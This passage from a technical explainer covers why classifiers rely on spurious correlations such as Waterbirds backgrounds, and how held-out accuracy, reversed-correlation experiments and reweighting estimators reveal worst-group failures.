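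Real inputs have many more dimensions. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, add them in the form of random noise $\delta$:

$$x = [\,Bz,\; y,\; \delta\,].$$

A linear model trained on 1,000 samples at $\rho = 0.9$, with $B = 10$ and 298 noise dimensions, reached 100% training accuracy but less than 40% test accuracy at $\rho = 0.1$, even after 50,000 passes through the data. It correctly classified about 90% of new majority samples and about 30% of new minority samples. The straight-line formula therefore gives a held-out accuracy of about 84%. A model using only the second feature would classify every sample correctly.

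An idealized version shows what the noise changes. Take 200 training samples, 10 of them mismatched, and keep $B = 10$. Suppose each sample's noise vector has squared length 300 and is perpendicular to all the others. Classifying by the bird alone requires $w_y = 1$, so the weights have squared length 1. Classifying by the background gives matched samples a margin of 1 with $w_z = 0.1$, which adds only 0.01 to the squared length. The 10 mismatched samples then have a margin of $-1$ and each need another 2. The model can supply this by adding a multiple of each sample's own noise vector to the weights, at a cost of $4/300$ per sample and without affecting any other training sample. The total is

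$$0.01 + 10 \times \frac{4}{300} \approx 0.14,$$

far less than 1.

The max-margin solution combines these ingredients and has squared length 0.12. The background contributes 0.78 to the margin of a matched sample, and the bird contributes 0.12. The solution classifies all 200 training samples correctly. The stored noise vectors don't help on new samples, so the model classifies 99.8% of matched samples correctly but less than 2% of mismatched ones. Its held-out accuracy is about 95%, and its accuracy at $\rho = 0.05$ is about 7%.

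Puli and colleagues prove more generally that if the minority group is small enough, the noise has enough dimensions and $B$ is large enough, then with high probability the nuisance contributes more than the semantic feature, and accuracy on new minority samples is at most 50%. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training samples.

Much of this reliance on the background comes from the large $B$, however. Puli and colleagues chose it to reflect evidence that networks typically learn shortcut features first, but a real background is not necessarily easier to use than a real bird. With $B = 1$ in the idealized example, the bird contributes more than the background, 0.31 against 0.25.

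The proposed remedy gives a partial test of the explanation on real data. A model that uses only the bird can give every sample the same margin, while a model that uses the background gives matched samples larger ones. Puli and colleagues therefore tried four losses that discourage large margins, on three datasets:

- Waterbirds.
- CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs where the label is hair colour and the nuisance is gender.
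- CivilComments, a collection of online comments where the label is toxicity and the nuisance is whether a comment mentions certain demographic groups.

Every loss beat ordinary training on every dataset, mostly by 5 to 10 points of worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, it rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. The worst-group error was still at least 17% on every dataset, so margins are probably only part of the reason real networks rely on the nuisance.

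Held-out accuracy is in practice an imperfect guide for choosing between models, even when the semantic feature determines the label and the highest possible score therefore requires relying on that feature more than on the nuisance. On CelebA, ordinary training reached 72.8% accuracy in the worst group when Puli and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group validation accuracy, but only 57.5% when they chose them by average accuracy over the two classes. With settings chosen the second way, the margin-controlling losses reached 70.3 to 76.7%.

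Nagarajan and colleagues had earlier explained the puzzle through the geometry of the semantic features. On two standard image collections, they found that a max-margin classifier needs longer weights to fit more images. A model can therefore save length by using the nuisance for the large majority group and the semantic features for the small remainder. Let $r$ be the length needed to fit the minority group from semantic features alone, divided by the length needed to fit all the data that way. With $B = 1$, the weight on the nuisance satisfies

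$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_z \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

At $r = 0.04$ the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the nuisance then lowers a sample's margin by at least 1.2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into an error. As the groups become equally hard to fit, $r$ approaches 1 and the weight approaches 0. Puli and colleagues object that a positive weight on the nuisance does not imply poor accuracy, and they give an example where a model with such a weight has 100% test accuracy.

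Stopping training after a finite time can by itself leave a model relying on the nuisance. This happens even in the example with just two features, where the max-margin solution ignores the nuisance. At the start of gradient descent, all samples have about the same loss, so the first updates move the nuisance's weight in proportion to $(2\rho - 1)B$. Later updates correct this very slowly, because the gradients shrink as the fit improves. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the nuisance's contribution, relative to that of the semantic feature, falls in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time.

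To isolate this effect in neural networks, they built a dataset containing each image twice, once with a matching nuisance and once with a mismatched one. They then duplicated the matched images until these outnumbered the mismatched ones ten to one. The extra copies do not change the max-margin solution, but networks trained on the unbalanced data were less robust to changes in the nuisance.

### Memorizing the minority group

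The noise vectors in the linear example stand for whatever is peculiar to one training image. A large network can use such peculiarities to fit every minority sample, as one did in the Waterbirds experiment described earlier. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues found much the same on CelebA and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words such as "never" tend to accompany contradictions. The minority groups can be tiny: only 1,387 of the 162,770 CelebA training images show blond men. The results for ordinary training were:

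| Dataset and training | Held-out accuracy | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 100% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds, strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong weight penalty | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 14.2% | 25.0% |
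| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 78.6% | 66.0% |

With standard settings, training accuracy reveals no problem even when it is checked group by group. A strong penalty on large weights, or stopping early, keeps the network from fitting every sample. This brings training accuracy in the worst group much closer to test accuracy, but mostly by lowering training accuracy. Held-out accuracy barely reflects these changes. On Waterbirds it varies by less than 4 points while worst-group test accuracy varies by more than 50, and on CelebA the weight penalty raised held-out accuracy by a point while accuracy in the worst group fell by 3 points.

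Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that a network may memorize the minority group instead of learning the semantic feature because this can require less memorization overall. Suppose 900 of 1,000 training samples are matched, and the semantic feature is noisy enough to mislead on 200 samples. A model that relies on the nuisance has to memorize 100 samples, compared with 200 for a model that relies on the semantic feature. Each memorized sample increases the norm of the weights, so the max-margin solution favours the nuisance. If half the samples were mismatched, a model that relies on the nuisance would have to memorize 500, and the max-margin solution would favour the semantic feature.

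In the simulations, larger models did worse on the minority group only when the majority group was large enough and the nuisance was informative enough relative to the semantic feature. When the nuisance carried no signal, the largest models did best.

The image experiments used a reweighted loss, which gives each group equal total weight. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit all the training data exceeded 60%. Under ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every size, so small networks are not safe without reweighting. Size matters under the reweighted loss because reweighting stops working once a model can fit every sample, since the max-margin solution is then the same whatever the sample weights.

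Discarding majority samples until the groups are equal in size changes the solution, because a model that relies on the semantic feature then has less to memorize. When Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues did this on CelebA, they kept only 3.4% of the training data, and a large network reached a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small reweighted network's 11.3%.

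Puli and colleagues point out that this theory assumes a noisy semantic feature, so the nuisance would help even an ideal learner. The theory therefore cannot explain failures where the semantic feature predicts the label perfectly, although the nuisance may help a network that extracts such a feature with errors for much the same reason.

### Features learned but underweighted

A model that fails on the minority group may still have learned to recognize the bird. Most image classifiers consist of a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which computes weighted sums of those numbers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, kept the extractor from ordinary training and fitted a new last layer to a small held-out set. The set had equally many images from each group,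 so the nuisance no longer predicted the label.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Held-out, before | Held-out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The new layer can only use information that the extractor already supplies, so much of the original failure came from how the old layer weighted that information. Held-out accuracy fell on all four datasets, so anyone using it to choose between models would have kept the originals. It probably fell on Waterbirds because networks do not recognize every bird, and using the background avoids some of those mistakes on the training distribution.

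Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Waterbirds models on images of birds on plain grey backgrounds. A model trained with a perfect correlation between bird and background scored 38.4% in its worst group on ordinary test images but 94% on the grey-background images. A model trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%.

These models had already learned from ImageNet, though. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted only the last layer on top of a feature extractor that had never been trained on Waterbirds, and accuracy in the worst group was 88.2%. Training the extractor on Waterbirds raised this only to 92.9%. These results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary training learns semantic features despite a spurious correlation, rather than preserving features learned elsewhere. Training the extractor helped more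 consistently on the other datasets.

Better evidence comes from networks without pre-training. Kirichenko and colleagues trained such networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, which was the nuisance, and a harder picture in the bottom half, which determined the label. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks scored 0% in the worst group. Training a new last layer still gave high accuracy if the bottom half showed digits or clothes, but not if it showed photographs of cars and trucks. When the halves agreed in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer came close to the best attainable accuracy even for the photographs.

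A network can therefore learn the semantic feature poorly when the nuisance is much simpler and always predicts the label in the training data. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) shows theoretically an even worse outcome, in which a small two-layer image network quickly learns the spurious feature and barely learns the semantic one.

Methods designed for robustness also seem to work mainly by improving the last layer. In experiments by Izmailov and colleagues, group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After they retrained the last layer of both models, group DRO reached 90.0% and ordinary training reached 91.1%. Across their datasets, no robust training method beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 points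 after this step.

Held-out accuracy is more informative about the feature extractor than about the whole model. Izmailov and colleagues compared 78 models on Waterbirds. Many had a worst-group accuracy of around 20%, which bore little relation to their held-out accuracy. After last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy increased roughly linearly with held-out accuracy. A high held-out score is thus decent evidence that a network's features would support a robust classifier, but its existing classifier may not be robust.

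The pattern also held on CelebA and a satellite-image dataset, but not on chest X-rays labelled for collapsed lung. In the X-rays, the nuisance is a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. The data contained no known images of healthy patients with a drain, so it was impossible to build a balanced set for retraining the last layer.

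## Controlled experiments in which the correlation is reversed

An experimenter who controls how the data are put together can measure accuracy on both sides of a shift. The usual design trains a model on data where the nuisance mostly agrees with the label, then tests it on data where the nuisance mostly disagrees. Puli and colleagues did this for four tasks in the 2021 paper that defines the nuisance-varying family. They set aside 20% of the training data for validation and averaged their results over ten training runs with different random seeds. Ordinary training (ERM) gave these scores:

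| Task | Training samples | Test samples | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy after reversal | Attainable without the nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian features | 10,000 | 2,000 | 84% | 39% | 62% |
| Colored-MNIST | 4,851 | 4,945 | 90% | 10% | 75% |
| Waterbirds | 3,510 | 400 | 91% | 66% | 90% |
| Chest X-rays | 12,446 | 400 | 89% | 37% | unknown |

The held-out accuracies are within seven points of each other, but the test accuracies range from 10% to 66%. The standard errors are at most 2 points, so variation between training runs does not explain the spread in test accuracy.

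### Why the test scores differ so much

In the first task, the input is the pair of mixed features from the theory section, $x_1 = y - z + \text{noise}$ and $x_2 = y + z + \text{noise}$. The label $y$ is now 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the nuisance $z$ is normal with standard deviation 1. The noise has standard deviation 3 in $x_1$ and 0.1 in $x_2$. In training, $z$ averages 0.5 when $y = 1$ and $-0.5$ when $y = 0$. At test, these averages are $-0.9$ and $0.9$, respectively. The best rule for the training distribution, calculated from these definitions, gives $x_2$ ten times the weight of $x_1$ and scores 85% on the training distribution and 39% on the test distribution. The trained networks scored 84% and 39%, so overfitting and poor training explain almost none of their failure. A rule that uses the sum of the two features, in which the nuisance cancels, scored 62% on the test set.

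Colored-MNIST consists of handwritten 0s and 1s in red or green. In training, 90% of the red images have label 0 and 90% of the green images have label 1, and the test set reverses this. The digit's shape matches the label only 75% of the time in both sets, so a model that ignores colour can't exceed 75% accuracy. If shape and colour mismatch the label independently, the best rule for the training distribution is to use colour alone, because colour is stronger evidence than shape when the two conflict. That rule scores 90% on held-out data and 10% on the test set, as the networks did. By the calculation in the theory section, 10% is the lowest test accuracy possible for a model with 90% held-out accuracy. But Puli and colleagues more or less guaranteed this result by making the digit's shape unreliable, so it is weak evidence about tasks where the semantic feature is reliable.

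Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, simulated a task where the semantic feature alone almost always predicts the label correctly. The only change between training and test is that the nuisance agrees with the label in 90% of the training samples and 50% of the test samples. The nuisance has five times the scale of the semantic feature, and the input also contains many pure-noise features. Logistic regression fitted to 1,000 samples still relied on the nuisance. With enough noise features, the model could memorize the minority group, as in the linear example of the previous section.

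*Whitening* the inputs first (centring them, giving them equal variance and removing their correlations) made test accuracy nearly perfect when there were fewer noise features than samples. For larger numbers of noise features, a theorem in the paper describes the limit as samples and noise features increase together. With the simulation's settings, the theorem gives the semantic feature a weight of about 0.97 and the nuisance a contribution of about 0.02, whatever the nuisance's scale. The correlation in the data therefore did not force the reliance on the nuisance.

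In Waterbirds, too, the semantic feature predicts the label well. Puli and colleagues re-split the dataset so that the background matched the bird type in 90% of training images and 10% of test images. A network with ImageNet pre-training scored 66% on the test set after ordinary training, compared with 90% for a model trained on images in which each type of bird was equally likely to appear on land or water. If this second model ignored the background, it would also score about 90% on the original training distribution, a point below the ordinary model. Using the background would then have raised held-out accuracy by about one point and lowered accuracy after the reversal by 24 points.

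The X-ray task mixes chest X-rays from two collections, CheXpert and MIMIC. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images come from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy images come from CheXpert. In the test set, these proportions are reversed. Puli and colleagues shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and kept equal numbers of pneumonia and healthy cases, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, which is better than the ordinary model's 37%.

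They could not build a reference model for this task because other nuisances would remain even if both collections contributed equally to each label. For example, neither collection records differences between the scanners used by a hospital's departments. The paper's training method reached 61%, so at least that much is attainable.

### The group accuracies behind the scores

Puli and colleagues report overall accuracies for Waterbirds and the X-rays, but the straight-line formula recovers the accuracy in each group. Let $H$ be the accuracy at an agreement rate of 0.9 and $S$ the accuracy at 0.1. Solving the two equations for the majority-group accuracy $a$ and the minority-group accuracy $c$ gives

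$$a = \frac{9H - S}{8}, \qquad c = \frac{9S - H}{8}.$$

On Waterbirds, this gives accuracies of about 94% in the majority group and 63% in the minority group. On the X-rays, it gives 95.5% and 30.5%. The two models do almost equally well in the majority group, which makes up nine tenths of the held-out data, but their minority-group accuracies differ by 32 points.

These figures are calculated, not measured. The calculation relies on the labels being equally common and the nuisance agreeing equally often with each, which Puli and colleagues arranged in both tasks. It also relies on the model doing equally well on a given group in the held-out and test data, which should hold if the images in each group come from the same pool. A 2-point error in the test score would change the minority-group estimate by 2.25 points but the majority-group estimate by only 0.25. Each estimate also averages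 over the two labels, so it could hide a difference between, for example, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

Puli and colleagues also tested the models at intermediate agreement rates. (Their $\rho$ is the share of samples that *disagree* with the training pattern, so their 0.7 is an agreement rate of 0.3.) Accuracy fell quickly as the agreement rate moved away from its training value. The formula gives the following values between the two measured endpoints:

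| Agreement rate | Waterbirds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (measured) | 91% | 89% |
| 0.5 (calculated) | 78.5% | 63% |
| 0.3 (calculated) | 72% | 50% |
| 0.1 (measured) | 66% | 37% |

By this calculation, the X-ray model is no better than chance once the agreement rate falls to 0.3. On Waterbirds, the correlation in training lowers test accuracy even when the background is uninformative at test. Models trained and tested on data in which bird and background were unrelated scored 89%, about 10 points more than the 78.5% calculated for the model trained at an agreement rate of 0.9.

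A full reversal is an extreme shift chosen by the experimenter. For each fall of 0.1 in the agreement rate, accuracy drops by about 3 points on Waterbirds and 6.5 points on the X-rays. If the agreement rate fell from 0.9 to 0.8, the X-ray model would still score 82.5%. In the experiment the rate falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and accuracy drops by 52 points. This drop shows that the model relies heavily on differences between the two collections, but it does not predict how much accuracy a hospital would lose, because that depends on how far the hospital's agreement rate differs from the one in training.

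### Cropping out the border

In both image tasks, Puli and colleagues identified a region that contains only the nuisance. The border of a Waterbirds image is mostly background, and the border of a chest X-ray shows no lung tissue. Cropping out the border made little difference. After the reversal, ordinary models trained on cropped images scored 65% on Waterbirds and 39% on the X-rays, compared with 66% and 37% for those trained on whole images.

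The nuisance extends beyond the border into the center of the image. In Waterbirds, the central patch is 196 by 196 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, so it keeps 77% of the image, including much of the background around the bird. On an X-ray, the scanner's traces extend to the lungs. A border that predicts the label is evidence that the dataset contains a nuisance, but removing the border leaves the nuisance in the rest of the image. The border is still useful for estimating how the nuisance varies, and the paper's training method uses it for this.

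### When more than one thing changes

A reversal keeps the backgrounds used in training, whereas a new setting often also brings unfamiliar ones, which can lower accuracy for other reasons. *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, separately tests the effects of re-pairing backgrounds with classes and of introducing new backgrounds. Its images show black silhouettes of handwritten digits on ordinary photographs. In training, each of the ten digits has its own set of photographs, so the photograph alone identifies the digit. One test set uses the same photographs but shuffles which digits they go with. Another uses photographs that never appear in training.

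With four photographs per digit, a small network scored 37.5% on the shuffled photographs and 45.7% on the unseen ones. Familiar but misleading backgrounds reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar ones. When Hidayat averaged the predictions of eight separately trained networks, the scores rose to 42.1% and 67.6%, widening the gap. A plausible explanation is that the networks make different mistakes on unfamiliar photographs, many of which cancel when averaged, whereas a familiar photograph pushes all the networks towards the same wrong digit. A network trained on the digits without photographs scored about 94%, so the silhouettes were legible.

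The thesis also shows how much reliance on a nuisance can vary when its correlation with the label stays the same. In training, the photograph always reveals the digit, regardless of how many photographs are used per digit. A single network's accuracy on shuffled photographs nevertheless rose from 37.5% with four photographs per digit to 71.3% with eight and over 91% with 32, presumably because more photographs are harder to memorize. Accuracy on new images with the original pairing stayed high throughout.

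The loss function and network size also affected accuracy. With eight photographs per digit, replacing the squared-error loss with cross-entropy lowered accuracy on the shuffled set by 33 points. Two larger networks, with about three and six times as many parameters, scored only 13.0% and 26.6%. Hidayat left out runs in which these larger networks failed to fit the original pairing, so the comparison of sizes is less reliable than the others.

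To check that the photographs caused the errors, Hidayat counted how often a prediction matched the digit whose set the photograph came from. With eight photographs per digit, this happened in 26.9% of cases for one network and 16.3% for the average of eight networks, which also classified 88.4% of the digits correctly. Since 16.3% and 88.4% add up to more than 100%, some of the shuffled images must have kept a photograph from their own digit's set. A model that ignored the photographs would therefore score above zero on this measure, and only the excess over that baseline shows reliance on them.

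An input can also contain several nuisances. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) uses the UrbanCars benchmark, in which the label is whether a car is an urban or a country type. The experimenters control both the scene and an added object, such as a traffic light or a cow. Each type of car can therefore appear in four combinations of scene and object, and one agreement rate no longer determines accuracy. If only the scene were reversed, a model that relied on the object could still do well and so look robust.

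### Correlations that nobody planted

Models trained on ordinary photographs also learn to associate objects with backgrounds, which experimenters can test by placing the objects on different backgrounds. When Xiao and colleagues swapped in backgrounds from randomly chosen classes, accuracy fell by 6 to 22 points across ten models.

In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) looked for the least favourable way to pair eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background, all cut from photographs. Each pairing puts every kind of object on its own kind of background. All the pairings use the same cut-outs and backgrounds, so only the combinations differ. Li used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest of the 40,320 possible pairings, then tested another 20 classifiers on new photographs.

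To control for the effect of pasting, Li also pasted each object back into its own photograph and excluded classifiers whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. The remaining 14 classifiers averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest pairing. Using different classifiers and photographs for the search and the test matters here because the hardest of 40,320 pairings will look harder than it is on the data used to find it.

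Most of the 6.6-point drop came from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. In the search, a building lowered accuracy on airplanes by 51 points compared with a plain grey background, whereas clouds lowered it by 4. No background changed accuracy on dogs by much more than 2 points. When Li left out the two objects and their two backgrounds, the remaining drop was too uncertain to count as evidence. The problem is therefore severe in a few classes, which the average doesn't show. Some of it may be visual, though, since an airplane could be hard to pick out against a building even for a model that had learned no relationship between the two.

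The hardest pairing did not clearly change which classifiers were better. Where one classifier reliably beat another across all the combinations, Li found no case that met the criterion for a reversal. Held-out accuracy can rank models wrongly, as explained in the theory section, but only if a shift affects the models very differently.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, gradually varied the mismatch between object and background. They erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps, and pasted in objects from classes increasingly different from the original. Accuracy declined steadily in all 35 models, by 9 to 19 points between the most and least similar classes, with no sharp boundary between harmless and misleading backgrounds. For some backgrounds, however, accuracy increased as the classes became less similar. The steady decline also depends on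 how similarity is measured. Bersch and colleagues used the internal weights of image classifiers, while a measure based on WordNet, a dictionary that organizes words by meaning, gave a different curve.

They also looked inside one of the models, which processes an image in small patches before combining them into an answer. In some of its mistakes, many patches contained evidence for the correct object. Re-ranking the answers by the evidence in the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop the method. This fits the earlier finding that networks often detect the semantic feature but give it too little weight.

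### Larger pre-trained models

Models with extensive pre-training don't always learn a correlation that an experimenter builds into the training set. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that three image models, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, did not seem to learn the Waterbirds correlation. The paper gives no explanation and drops the measurement as uninformative. Reversing a correlation that a model has not learned should make little difference to its accuracy, and that result is not evidence of how the model would respond to a nuisance it has learned.

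Pre-trained models can also do badly on one group even when they haven't been trained on Waterbirds. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, which classify images by matching them to written descriptions. On a balanced Waterbirds test set, CLIP averaged 74.5% but scored 51.3% in its worst group, and SigLIP 2 averaged 72.4% and scored 50.9%. Both may have learned from ordinary photographs that waterbirds appear near water, but worst-group accuracy alone cannot distinguish this from difficulty with one type of bird on any background.

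An experimenter can also vary the correlation during pre-training. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) studies the traces that cameras and their settings leave in photographs. Its experiment used three training sets of 6.4 million images each, in which the association between camera settings and the subject of the photograph had a strength of 0.40, 0.26 or 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger the association, the worse the models were at predicting what the images showed. However, the researchers strengthened the association by keeping only the 40 most common topics for each combination of camera settings, so a narrower range of images may also have contributed.

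Fine-tuned language models can also fail when the correlation is reversed. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all other reviews had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The test data had the opposite correlation. Each prompt also listed the topics mentioned in the review, which made mentions of ambiance easy to find. This model was less accurate on the test data than one trained on data without the correlation.

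Wichers and colleagues removed most of this loss by adding an instruction to the training prompts to rate reviews mentioning ambiance more highly, then leaving it out at test time. Instructions about an unrelated topic were much less effective. The reviews and ratings were the same with and without the instruction, so how much a model relies on a cue can depend on how the training prompts describe the task as well as on the correlation in the data.

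Fine-tuning on examples where a spurious cue misleads models can also improve robustness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on mixtures with different shares of such examples, then tested them on kinds of spurious correlation absent from the fine-tuning data. As the share increased, accuracy rose on these new kinds of correlation but fell on ordinary examples.

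## Estimating shifted accuracy by reweighting held-out data

Most people who test a classifier can't rebuild their dataset with the correlation reversed, but they have labelled data from the training distribution, which usually include a few minority samples. In the running example, one held-out image in ten shows a bird against the unusual background. Giving these images more weight makes the held-out set resemble one in which the background doesn't help predict the bird. If every background has been recorded, the right weights can be found by counting. Nuisance-only samples help when the backgrounds haven't been recorded, or when the nuisance, such as a strip of pixels, takes too many values to count.

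### The estimator

Puli and colleagues proposed the weights in 2021, mainly as a way to train better models. Estimating the accuracy of an existing model $f$ with them takes three steps:

1. Fit a model to nuisance-only samples so that it outputs $\hat p(y \mid z)$, the probability of each label given the nuisance.
2. Give each labelled held-out sample the weight $w_i = p(y_i)/\hat p(y_i \mid z_i)$, where $p(y_i)$ is the overall frequency of that sample's label.
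3. Run $f$ on the full held-out inputs and compute the weighted share it gets right:

$$\hat A = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The nuisance-only samples affect only the weights, and $f$ still sees whole images.

To see why this works, write the training distribution as $p_{tr}(z)\,p_{tr}(y \mid z)\,p(x \mid y, z)$ and multiply it by the exact weight:

$$\frac{p(y)}{p_{tr}(y \mid z)} \cdot p_{tr}(z)\, p_{tr}(y \mid z)\, p(x \mid y, z) = p(y)\, p_{tr}(z)\, p(x \mid y, z) = p_\perp(y, z, x).$$

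The factor that linked the label to the nuisance cancels, which leaves the nuisance-randomized distribution. A weighted average over the training distribution therefore equals a plain average over the nuisance-randomized one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{tr}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) = y]\big] = \Pr\nolimits_\perp[f(x) = y].$$

The same argument shows that the weights average 1, so with exact weights and plenty of data, dividing by their sum gives nearly the same result as dividing by the number of examples. Reweighting can't correct for a combination that never occurs in the held-out data, such as healthy patients with chest drains in the earlier X-ray example.

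The nuisance-only model must not be used to weight the samples it was trained on. A flexible network can memorize those samples and give each one's label a probability of 1. If the labels are equally common, every weight is then 0.5, and the estimate equals the ordinary held-out accuracy. Puli and colleagues avoid this by *cross-fitting*, in which they split the data into five parts, train a model on four of them, use it to weight the fifth, and repeat until every part has weights. Someone with a separate training set can fit the nuisance-only model on that set instead.

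Estimated weights can also change the label frequencies. Puli and colleagues correct for this with a second weight, equal to the label's original frequency divided by its frequency in the reweighted data.

### The cost in precision

Puli and colleagues held out 702 Waterbirds images, about 632 matched and 70 mismatched. With $\rho = 0.9$ and equally common labels, a matched image has a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ and a mismatched one has a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. Each group then has a total weight of about 351, so the estimate is the plain average of the two group accuracies.

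Half of the estimate now depends on 70 images. The *effective sample size* expresses the loss of precision as the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Here it is about 253. For the ordinary Waterbirds model, the standard error rises from about 1 point for held-out accuracy to almost 3 points for the reweighted estimate.

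The method can also estimate accuracy at other agreement rates. For $\rho = 0.1$, the weights are $0.1/0.9 = 0.11$ for matched images and $0.9/0.1 = 9$ for mismatched ones. The effective sample size falls to about 87 and the standard error rises to about 5 points. Labelling 87 images from the reversed distribution would be about as informative and would not require a nuisance-only model.

Stronger correlations make the problem worse. If the background matched the bird in 99% of the training data, 702 held-out images would include only about seven mismatched ones. Each would get a weight of 50, and the effective sample size for the nuisance-randomized estimate would be about 28.

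### Errors in the nuisance-only model

The weights divide by a probability, so small errors matter most when that probability is small. Suppose the nuisance-only model gives the usual label a probability of 0.95 when the true probability is 0.90. The weight of a mismatched image doubles from 5 to 10, while the weight of a matched image barely changes. Mismatched images then carry 68% of the total weight instead of half. The ordinary Waterbirds model in the previous section was about 94% accurate on matched images and 63% on mismatched ones, so its estimated accuracy falls from 78.5% to 73%. If the nuisance-only model were underconfident and gave 0.85, the estimate would be 82%.

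In the overconfident case, the average weight is 1.47 when it should be 1. Without dividing by the sum of the weights, the estimated accuracy would be 107%. The average weight is therefore worth checking before looking at the estimate. Puli and colleagues warn that deep networks tend to give inflated probabilities, and they suggest calibration-focused training or averaging several networks. (A model is calibrated if, among the cases where it gives a probability of 0.9, it is right 90% of the time.)

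Even when the weights average 1, a perfectly calibrated model can miss part of the nuisance. Suppose the border of an image shows the wrong kind of background 5% of the time, regardless of the bird. The label then matches the border in 86% of images, and a calibrated model predicts it with that probability. The weights average 1 and make the border independent of the label, but the actual background still agrees with the label in 66% of the weighted data, so the estimate is 83% instead of 78.5%. If the border is wrong 20% of the time, weighting only lowers the agreement between background and label from 90% to 83%, and the estimate is 89%, barely below the held-out accuracy of 91%.

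If a nuisance-only sample shows too little of the nuisance, the full model looks safer than it is. Leftover traces of the bird also distort the weights.

### Checking the estimator against published scores

Puli and colleagues use the weights in a training method called *Nuisance-Randomized Distillation* (NuRD). NuRD first approximates the nuisance-randomized distribution, either by reweighting the training data or by generating new samples. It then trains a classifier on the result, with a penalty that discourages the classifier's internal summary of the input from carrying information about the nuisance. The penalty is meant to handle features that mix the label and the nuisance, which randomization alone doesn't remove.

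For each NuRD model, the paper reports accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, on held-out data from the first step, and on the reversed test set. The first and last of these allow a check on the middle one. Accuracy is a straight line in the agreement rate, and 0.5 lies halfway between 0.9 and 0.1, so nuisance-randomized accuracy should be the average of the other two. The midpoints in this table are arithmetic on the published scores:

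| Task and first step | Held-out | Reweighted or generated data | Midpoint (calculated) | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST, reweighting | 75% | 74% | 75% | 75% |
| Waterbirds, reweighting | 85% | 81% | 84% | 83% |
| Chest X-rays, reweighting | 75% | 68% | 68% | 61% |
| Colored-MNIST, generation | 73% | 80% | 70.5% | 68% |
| Chest X-rays, generation | 70% | 90% | 55.5% | 41% |

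The reweighted estimates are within 3 points of the midpoint. The Waterbirds estimate is lower than both the held-out and the test accuracy, which is inconsistent with the straight line. Uniform overconfidence in the weights can't explain this, because even the minority-group accuracy implied by the two endpoints is almost 83%. Chance is a plausible explanation, since the published standard errors are 1 to 2 points.

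This test is weaker than it looks, because a NuRD model is supposed to be equally accurate in both groups, and when it is, any weights give the right answer. Without the weights, the estimate on Colored-MNIST would have been 75%, exactly the midpoint. On Waterbirds it would have been 85%, which is closer to the test accuracy than the reweighted estimate.

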